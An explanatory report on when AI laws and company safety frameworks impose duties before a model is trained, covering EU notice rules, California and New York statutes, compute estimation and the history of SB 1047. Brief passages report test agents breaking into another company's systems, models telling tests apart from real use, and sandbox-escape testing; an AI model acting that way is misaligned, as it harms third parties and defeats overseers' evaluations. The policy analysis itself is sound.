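# What AI laws and company safety frameworks require before a model is trained

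## What is decided before a training run starts

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights as it processes examples. A training run is one planned period of this process. Most rules for advanced AI take effect when a developer releases the finished model, but a smaller number apply before a training run or from the moment it starts. These earlier rules come from American states, the European Union, and AI companies' public promises about their own conduct. The timing matters because developers make several choices before training that are expensive to reverse later.

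### From plan to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that often overlap.

Before training starts, the developer decides how much computing power to use. Building a model's general abilities occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so the company has to reserve chips, electricity and money well ahead. Engineers call the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model its training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). This number determines which models several laws cover, since a developer can estimate it in advance. Before the run starts, the company can still shrink, postpone or abandon it and use the chips for other work. Once the run is under way, the company can stop but loses what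 it has spent, so a company that has already paid most of the cost has a strong reason to finish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

Developers next choose the training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. Staff remove duplicates and can also take out dangerous material, such as virology papers that might teach a model about pathogens. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, some of them without text on biology that could be used for weapons as well as medicine. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, while safeguards that earlier researchers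 had added after training usually failed within several hundred steps. A developer who leaves the material in and later wants it out must therefore retrain from scratch or rely on safeguards that anyone with the weights can probably undo. Removing useful material by mistake is easier to fix, because the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. This helps legitimate biologists, but it also weakens the safeguard.

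Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase of training. The model processes billions or trillions of examples and becomes a base model with broad abilities and little polish. Once pretraining begins, the developer has a model to test, both during the run and at the end of it, and weights that could be stolen. A thief could remove the safeguards from stolen weights, and the developer could not recover every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known theft of weights that had been confirmed and publicly documented up to December 2025, but it judged that some protections, such as securing data centres and the supply of hardware, would likely take years to put in place. A company that starts on these protections only after finding that its base model is dangerous is starting too late.

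Post-training is further training of the same model after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and tests until the model behaves as they want. They can redo much of this work by returning to a saved base model, which costs less than a new pretraining run. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, so developers learn less about the final model from testing the base model.

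Models also increasingly work as agents, which use software tools and take actions on computers. Retraining a model does not undo what it has already done to other people's computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes the company made afterwards, including disconnecting its research clusters from the internet.

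A developer's employees often use a model before the public does. OpenAI treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with one safety review before it begins and another before the model leaves it. The company can withdraw a model from its staff at any time, but it is harder to undo what the model has already contributed, such as code or research towards its own successor. Because of this concern, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Outsiders see little of internal deployment, although the most capable systems are often at this stage and not yet on sale.

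A developer that releases a model through its own website or programming interface keeps the weights, so it can still add filters, retrain the model, block a user or end the service. It permanently loses that control if it publishes the weights for download, because copies remain on machines it does not own.

### Capability thresholds and evaluations

Most leading companies use capability thresholds to decide how much protection a model needs. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. To set one, developers start from a threat model, a plausible way the model could lead to a catastrophe, and work out what capabilities the model would need for that to happen. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, the three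 most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds for a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. For a High model, OpenAI must have suitable security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before deployment. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

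An evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability. Evaluators put expert-written questions to the model, give it tasks in a simulated setting, or run uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps novices with a dangerous task. They have to try hard to draw out the ability, because a half-hearted attempt makes the model look weaker than it is. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to do this.

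Even a careful evaluation can fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterward. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A threshold can therefore trigger safeguards without a clear measurement, if the developer treats doubt as a reason to act.

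### Statutes, codes and company frameworks

A statute binds every developer within its scope. The two statutes that come up most often in this field are the EU AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models. The European Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them, and California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

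The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which gives providers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. Providers that don't sign must still meet all of the Act's requirements and demonstrate their compliance by other means.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. METR counted twelve such policies at the end of 2025, and eight of them set conditions under which the company would halt development. The company enforces the policy itself, through internal committees and its board, and can rewrite it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks and no standardised audits. It also cites a study that found companies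 had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

Laws and company frameworks have begun to overlap. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which turns part of a company's own policy into a legal duty. Companies therefore have reason to choose carefully what that framework contains. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. It left the internal practices that go further than the law in its Preparedness Framework. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* cover models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Regulators would probably find it harder to enforce a promise about training that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

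### Five things a rule can require

A duty before training is a requirement that the developer must meet before a run starts. It can be minimal or extensive.

The lightest requirement is to notify an authority, which does not by itself change how the developer trains the model. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training compute. The provider may learn this while it is still planning the run.

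A rule can also require a written plan. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers adopt a safety protocol before training. A safety case, which aviation and nuclear power already use, is more demanding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough in a given setting. A safety framework sets out what a company will do across all its advanced models, whereas a safety case has to show that the result is acceptable for one of them. The paper is mainly about deployment but notes that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes a similar position. It argues for structured safety documentation as a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement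 learning run, and calls full safety cases an aspiration.

A capability forecast is a stated prediction, made before a model exists, of what it will be able to do or when it will cross a threshold. The EU Code requires signatories to make this kind of forecast. They must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one their model has not yet reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

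Safeguards are more demanding because the developer has to build something. One example from company practice is OpenAI's isolation of its training clusters. Engineers must finish the sandboxes and network barriers before a model can train inside them. The company also tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

Finally, a rule can require a developer not to start training. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026, though no law required it to. Asianet Newsable reported that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and that it might wait longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)"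 to hold it back when something looks wrong. He wants legislation requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model.

### Measuring a model that does not exist yet

All of these duties share a difficulty. Developers must choose some of the safeguards before the model exists, when they cannot yet measure its dangerous capabilities.

The direct way for a developer to find out whether training on the virology papers would take a model across the biological threshold is to train it on them, but removing them afterward means starting over. Similarly, an evaluation may show that the weights need protection against a well-equipped state, but the weights have existed since the first day of the run, and the protection may take years to build. Containment is easier to correct, since engineers can tighten a sandbox halfway through a run if an early test alarms them. The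 problem is therefore greatest for data, serious for the slower kinds of security, and milder for monitoring and isolation.

It also limits what a developer can prove in a safety case before training. The simplest argument in the paper by Buhl and colleagues is that the system would be unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence for this is evaluation results, which don't exist before the run. The paper's sketch of a safety case leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software and for some additional training, after which the developer must write a new case. A larger model pretrained from scratch would be well outside that margin.

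A developer can respond by forecasting the model's capabilities from earlier models and the planned training compute, then choosing safeguards to match. The forecast may be wrong, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The developer can also install strong safeguards whatever the forecast, though the model may turn out not to need them. A third option is to test at intervals during the run and stop if the model nears a threshold. This works only for dangers that grow slowly enough for a test to catch them in time, and the results come too late to inform the choice of training data.

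A law, a code or a company promise may require some of this, or it may require only tests on the finished model. We can distinguish these cases by asking whether the developer must forecast what the model will be able to do and whether safeguards must operate during training.

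## When a duty begins to bind

A rule about training could start to apply, for example, when a company settles its plans or when the chips start running. The timing determines whether the developer must act while it can still change the run cheaply. The EU AI Act sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

### Four possible triggers

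Lawmakers can tie a duty to planned compute, which lets it apply months before training. The developer estimates how many operations training will take, and the duty applies if the total is above a set threshold. An authority can later check the estimate against records such as chip reservations, power contracts and budgets.

Intent to train can come even earlier, because a company may decide to build a very large model before settling on its size. But intent is harder to prove, and a company can change its mind without leaving much trace.

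The start of the training run is the easiest moment to put a date on. By then the company has chosen most of its data and assigned its chips, so a duty that begins at that point mainly affects how the run proceeds.

Finally, the duty could begin when the running total of operations crosses the threshold. Nobody has to predict the total, but the weights may have existed for weeks by then. If a model finishes just above the threshold, its developer learns only near the end of training that the law covers it.

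Lawmakers combine these triggers. The EU uses planned compute or, as a fallback, the point when training actually crosses the compute threshold. California and New York combine the start of the training run with the developer's intentions.

### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the day the model meets the requirement or the day "it becomes known that it will be met".

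The second of those dates can fall before training. According to the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 112*), developers allocate computing resources upfront and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission wants providers to estimate their total compute before they start the large pretraining run, because they plan and allocate compute before then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week limit applies. If it is below, the provider should track its actual and expected compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

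The notice gives the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how the provider reached it. The provider may add arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, including forecasts of its test results, but the provider's obligations continue while the Commission considers those arguments. The provider doesn't need permission to train and can start the run the day it sends the notice.

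The EU duty to notify can start even earlier, because the guidelines set a latest moment for the estimate but no earliest one. A company that makes the estimate three months ahead must send its notice well before training, while one that makes it the evening before could send the notice almost two weeks into the run. The notice is therefore due before training only if the developer plans early, though most developers of very large models have to.

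Providers could also dispute what "known" means. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a notice if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, which is a lower standard than knowing that it will. A company that thinks there is a 60% chance it will extend a run past 10²⁵ would probably have to notify under the guidelines, but it could argue that the Act itself doesn't yet require this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, the Commission will enforce the Act on its own reading. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

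The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that became applicable on 27 July. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make fake nude images, but no change to the compute threshold or the notice. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no amendment to the articles on the threshold and the notice.

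The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. A low threshold covers more developers, including some whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. It also makes it easier to settle when the duty begins for the largest developers, because their plans are so far above 10²⁵ that they can hardly claim not to know they will cross the threshold.

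### "Intends to use" in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations to do it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review's summary, it similarly covers a person who is training or starting to train a model using, or intending to use, that much computing power.

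To count as a frontier developer, a company must have begun training a model and must have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on it. A company that has bought the chips and written the plan but has not begun training is not yet a frontier developer on account of that model. Once training begins, the law covers the company immediately if it intends to pass 10²⁶ operations, and otherwise only after it has passed that total. Without the words "intends to use", a company could train for months before it had any duties.

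SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, that wording would exclude every unfinished model, and the statute's words about initiating training and intending to use compute would have no effect. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless, so the better view is that a model planned to exceed that threshold counts as a frontier model from the first day of training.

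The wording matters most for newcomers. A company that has already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer regardless of its plans. A company training its first such model must report critical safety incidents once it has that status. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also have a published safety framework. Other duties, such as publishing a transparency report on a new model, apply only at deployment, even if the law covers the developer from the first day of training.

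### The federal rule that looked ahead

The United States briefly had a federal requirement that applied at an earlier stage. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence. The order required companies developing certain powerful AI models, or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them, to tell the government about "ongoing or planned" training and how they protected it against theft and tampering. The interim threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

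In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to conduct one within six months. The department would then have sent them questions on topics including security and test results. The fixed schedule would have reduced a problem that the EU notice leaves open, because companies would have had less to gain from delaying their estimates. The government would usually have learned of a planned run before it began, although a company that decided suddenly could still have started one between reports.

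President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalized the rule. The state laws kept the order's 10²⁶ threshold but do not require developers to report planned runs.

### Counting the operations

All of these triggers depend on an estimate, and the European Commission describes two ways to make one. The first starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they run in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that speed that the chips actually achieve (U):

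C = N × L × H × U

The second starts from the model. For many large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, which include the weights, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters.

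For the EU threshold, the developer adds up the compute for everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. This last exclusion could matter a great deal because a small model can gain abilities from a parent that took far more compute to train.

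The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly judges it accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous, but a developer estimating before training can't know how often chips will fail or how much post-training the model will need.

### One model and two thresholds

Take a company that plans a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10¹¹) and 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10¹³). Pretraining will need

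6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about seven times the EU threshold and 72% of the American one. A 30% error in either direction would not move it across either threshold. If reinforcement learning takes another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total rises to 1.12 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds, though a 30% error could bring it back below the American one.

Suppose the company uses 20,000 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations a second and achieve half of that, the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in one of its examples. The cluster performs about 8.5 × 10²³ operations a day. It passes the EU threshold on day 12 and finishes pretraining on day 85. If reinforcement learning follows immediately at the same speed, the cluster passes the American threshold on day 118. Suppose also that the company settles its estimate 60 days before the run and has never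 trained a model this large, and that both state laws are in force.

| Day | What happens | EU notice | State laws, if the company planned the reinforcement learning from the outset | State laws, if it decides on day 80 to add it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days before | Company settles its estimate | Two weeks begin | Do not apply yet | Do not apply yet |
| 46 days before | | Last day to notify | Do not apply yet | Do not apply yet |
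| Day 1 | Pretraining starts | Already sent | Apply | Do not apply yet |
| Day 12 | Total passes 10²⁵ | Already sent | Apply | Do not apply yet |
| Day 80 | Company approves extra training, in the second case | No new notice | Apply | Probably apply |
| Day 118 | Total passes 10²⁶ | No new notice | Apply | Apply on any reading |

The EU notice is due on the same day in both cases, because pretraining alone takes the model over the threshold. The EU's continuing duties to assess and reduce risk apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pretraining run on day 1.

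In America, the plan for reinforcement learning changes when the laws begin to apply by 79 days, or by 117 if they apply only once training crosses the threshold, even if the hardware, data and model are identical. During that time the company would have no duty under either law to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of the weights that led to someone's death or injury.

This gives a company near the threshold a reason to leave later training out of its first plan. An investigator could look for evidence in budgets and chip reservations, since a company that has reserved its cluster for 131 days will struggle to show that it intended to use only 85. But many companies don't know how much reinforcement learning they will do until they have seen the base model, so they may expect to pass 10²⁶ without having decided to. The EU's test of what is reasonably likely covers this case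 better than a test of intent does.

### A new model on an old base

When the original provider of a base model applies reinforcement learning to it to build a new product, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. It counts compute from the first pretraining run, so a base model that finished training below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can exceed it years later. If the provider has already notified the Commission of the base model, it does not appear to owe a second notice, however much more capable the new version is.

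The same approach can also delay compliance. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies that deadline throughout such a model's lifecycle. A company that extends a base model from 2024 can therefore argue that the 2027 deadline also covers the new version. It would not get this extra time if it pretrained a new model from scratch.

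As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, a third is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that added 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning to the other company's model would have to notify the Commission itself. If the modifying company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model falls to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

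SB 53 also counts the compute used for later reinforcement learning together with that used for the original training. A company building on its own old base model has already "initiated" training, so deciding to take the total past 10²⁶ operations could make it a frontier developer before the new run starts. It would then have a duty before that run, but only because the base was old. The wording is less clear for a company building on someone else's base model. The model's total includes the original run, but the definition of a developer depends on the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". This suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning on another company's very large model is not enough to make a company a frontier developer.

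### A run that overshoots its estimate

A developer may estimate in good faith that training will take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and end up using 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is within the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. It has done nothing wrong by starting without giving notice. But it must track the total during training, and the two weeks for giving notice begin when it learns that the model will cross the threshold. If it decides halfway through to train on more data, and this will take the model over the threshold, the two weeks begin with that decision, even though the model crosses some weeks later.

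SB 53 does not similarly require companies to keep a forecast up to date. A company that expected to stop at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations but passes 10²⁶ becomes a frontier developer when it crosses that threshold, or earlier if it foresaw the overrun and chose to continue. The law covers the company only from that point, when the model is nearly finished and the easiest opportunities to change the run have passed.

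### A model that never reaches the EU market

The AI Act's duties fall on a "provider", who develops a model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly. Its examples include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that trains a model in America with 10²⁷ FLOP and never offers it in Europe might therefore have to give notice if the model writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, but probably would not if staff use it only for experiments.

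Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four ways to read the Act as covering it and examines objections, chiefly the Act's exception for scientific research and development. That exception could be very wide if it includes a company's research on its own next model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. She starts from the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that OpenAI had never released played the broadest confirmed role in that break-in.

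Even on the broad view, a company may not owe notice before training. The European Commission expects notice from developers who plan to train "with a view to placing the model on the market", so the duty depends on their plans for the model as well as for compute. When a run starts, the company may not know whether it will sell the model in Europe or use it for anything essential. If it trains for internal research and decides a year later to launch in Europe, it could owe its first notice long after training has ended.

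California's definition of a frontier developer does not require a company to put a model on the market, so a company can qualify by training a model it never releases. New York requires a connection with the state, but the National Law Review notes that developing or operating the model partly in New York is enough.

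## California's SB 1047: a safety protocol before training

In 2024 California nearly enacted a much fuller set of duties before training. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to have security measures, a means of shutdown and a written safety protocol in place before training began. The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The first drafts exempted developers from most of these duties if they could show in advance that a model would be harmless. Legislators removed that exemption by the final version, which applied the duties to every model above a certain size.

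### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model", a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The developer had to calculate this cost using average cloud-computing prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model also produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill was aimed at future models. A June analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models at the time were trained with roughly a tenth of the threshold compute.

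The cost condition could have excluded some very large models. A run of 1.12 × 10²⁶ operations on the 20,000 chips of the earlier example takes 131 days, or about 63 million chip-hours. If the average cloud price were below $1.59 per chip-hour, the run would cost less than $100 million and the developer would have no duties under the bill. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from yearly adjustments for inflation.

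A developer would have had to judge from its own plans whether the bill applied. The bill had no separate rule for a training run that started below the threshold and grew past it, so a developer in that position would have begun training without a protocol it turned out to need.

### The eight duties before training

Section 22603(a) lists what a developer had to do "before beginning to initially train a covered model". Most of the items refer to "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from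 information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The developer's first duty was to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections against unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it and unsafe modification after training. These protections had to suit the model's risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", which are well-resourced, expert intruders usually associated with states.

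The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative of the model, such as a fine-tuned version, that the developer controlled. Before a shutdown, it had to consider whether stopping suddenly could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The third duty was to write a safety and security protocol. It had to set out protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to identify a procedure for testing the finished model and its derivatives for that risk. The developer had to explain how the tests dealt with later modifications and with the possibility of someone using the model to create another covered model. The protocol also had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, how the developer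 would implement its safeguards and meet its other obligations, and the procedure for changing the protocol. All of this had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it.

The developer also had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, keep an unredacted copy of the protocol until five years after the model was last available, and review the protocol every year. A yearly review can't be finished before training starts, so the developer presumably only needed to have the arrangements in place by then.

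The seventh duty was to publish the protocol and send the same version to the attorney general, with redactions only where reasonably necessary for public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full text. After a material change, the developer had 30 days to publish a new version. The developer did not need anyone's approval to start training.

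Finally, the developer had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. This left room for safeguards the Legislature had not thought of, but gave developers little idea of what a court might expect.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to act when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down its training. If a developer rented chips, the cluster's operator would therefore also have been able to stop the run.

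### What could wait until the model was in use

The bill set separate duties for the developer to meet before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The bill prohibited the use or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

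These duties also applied to internal use. A company would have had to complete the assessment before its staff used a new model to write code for the model's successor, even if it never sold the model. In the February draft, the duties applied only before "commercial, public, or widespread use".

The bill would have required yearly independent audits starting in 2026. The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

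The prohibition did not cover training. If a developer had tested a half-finished model and found that it could help build a biological weapon, the developer could not have released the model in that state, but no clause expressly required the developer to stop training. It would have had to stop only if its own protocol made such a result a condition for shutdown, or if a court decided that continuing showed a lack of reasonable care.

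### The limited duty exemption

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, required a developer to determine before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about it. The Legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024.

To do so, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A capability was hazardous if people could use it to cause a harm listed in the bill that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and account for modifications after training, such as fine-tuning, access to new tools or the removal of safeguards.

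The only evidence the draft described for this determination was a comparison on benchmarks, the standard tests for measuring models. A developer could make the determination if the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model known to be safe. That other model could be one that was too small to be covered by the bill and "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that already had a positive determination. The developer also had to take account of official guidance and industry practice, then certify the basis for its determination under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

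The first company to train a covered model would have found this comparison hard to make, because few developers would use more than 10²⁶ operations to build something less capable than a small model. It could still have trained the model with all the required safeguards, tested it and obtained a determination afterwards. A second company planning a weaker model could then have compared its plans with the first company's model, certified before training and skipped most of the duties. The exemption before training would therefore mainly have helped companies behind the leaders.

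This certificate was a capability forecast, since the developer had to state what the model would be unable to do before it existed. Knowingly making a false certificate was a crime. A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model if it adopted the safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained. No developer had to predict which dangerous abilities a model would have or when they would appear.

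In April the California Legislature made even the inquiry optional by replacing "shall determine" with "may determine". It renamed the result the "limited duty exemption" and added that the planned model must not have greater general capability than the model used for comparison. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a later amendment also let the developer give "reasonable assurance" that the model would lack hazardous capabilities, instead of having to exclude the possibility.

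The April text protected a developer whose forecast was wrong if it had made the mistake in good faith, reported it within 30 days of finishing training, and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped. Yet the duty to test a model at the end of training applied only to models without the exemption, so a developer with an optimistic forecast could avoid the test most likely to expose its mistake. Even if the developer found the mistake, the weights would already have spent months without the security the bill otherwise required.

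A developer relying on the exemption also risked being judged in hindsight. Its forecast was unreasonable, and so gave no protection, if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable danger or a weakness in its testing. The draft treated a danger as foreseeable if another developer or a recognised standards body had identified it by the time of release. Read literally, the draft could make a forecast unreasonable because of something others discovered during the training run, even if the forecast was careful when made.

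### Why the Assembly committee removed it

The exemption lasted until June 2024, when the Assembly committee proposed removing it. In its analysis, the committee said that asking developers to assess a model before it existed was confusing. It quoted an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill on behalf of a group of trade associations. The Chamber argued that developers had to know whether a model qualified before they could train it, but could find out only by training it. It called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models at all.

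The Chamber was right about the evidence, since even the benchmark comparison depended on a forecast of the model's scores, but it overstated the consequence. The exemption was optional by then, and a developer who could not claim it could still train under the full set of duties. A different clause came closer to the trap the Chamber described. It required developers to refrain from training while there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. Adopting a protocol did not satisfy this clause if the risk remained. The committee's amendments deleted the clause as well.

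The committee also argued that, because the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them from every safeguard because their developers expected them to be harmless. This objection of principle is the better one because it would hold even if forecasts were fairly reliable. A cautious developer can still be wrong about a single model, and the exemption removed the protections that would have limited the damage.

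### The standard of care and enforcement before harm

The June version of the bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version required "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. To give reasonable assurance, a developer needs good grounds for believing that the model will be safe. Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, so a careful company can meet it even if its model turns out to be dangerous. This standard suits a duty before training better because a court can examine the developer's conduct at that stage, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested.

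Under the final bill, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a developer could not excuse a weak protocol merely by showing that its competitors' protocols were equally weak.

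Legislators also reversed the conditions for enforcement. Under the February version of the bill, a court could fine a developer for any violation but could grant an injunction only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the final bill, a court could grant an injunction without either condition, but could fine a developer for breaking its safety duties only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

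| | February 2024 | June 2024, as the committee proposed | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment about capabilities before training | Developer must consider whether it can rule out hazardous ones | None | None |
| Ban on starting to train | If an unreasonable risk remains | None | None |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
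| Fines without harm or imminent threat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Injunctions without harm or imminent threat | No | No | Yes |
| Recipient of the protocol | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general, and the public in redacted form |

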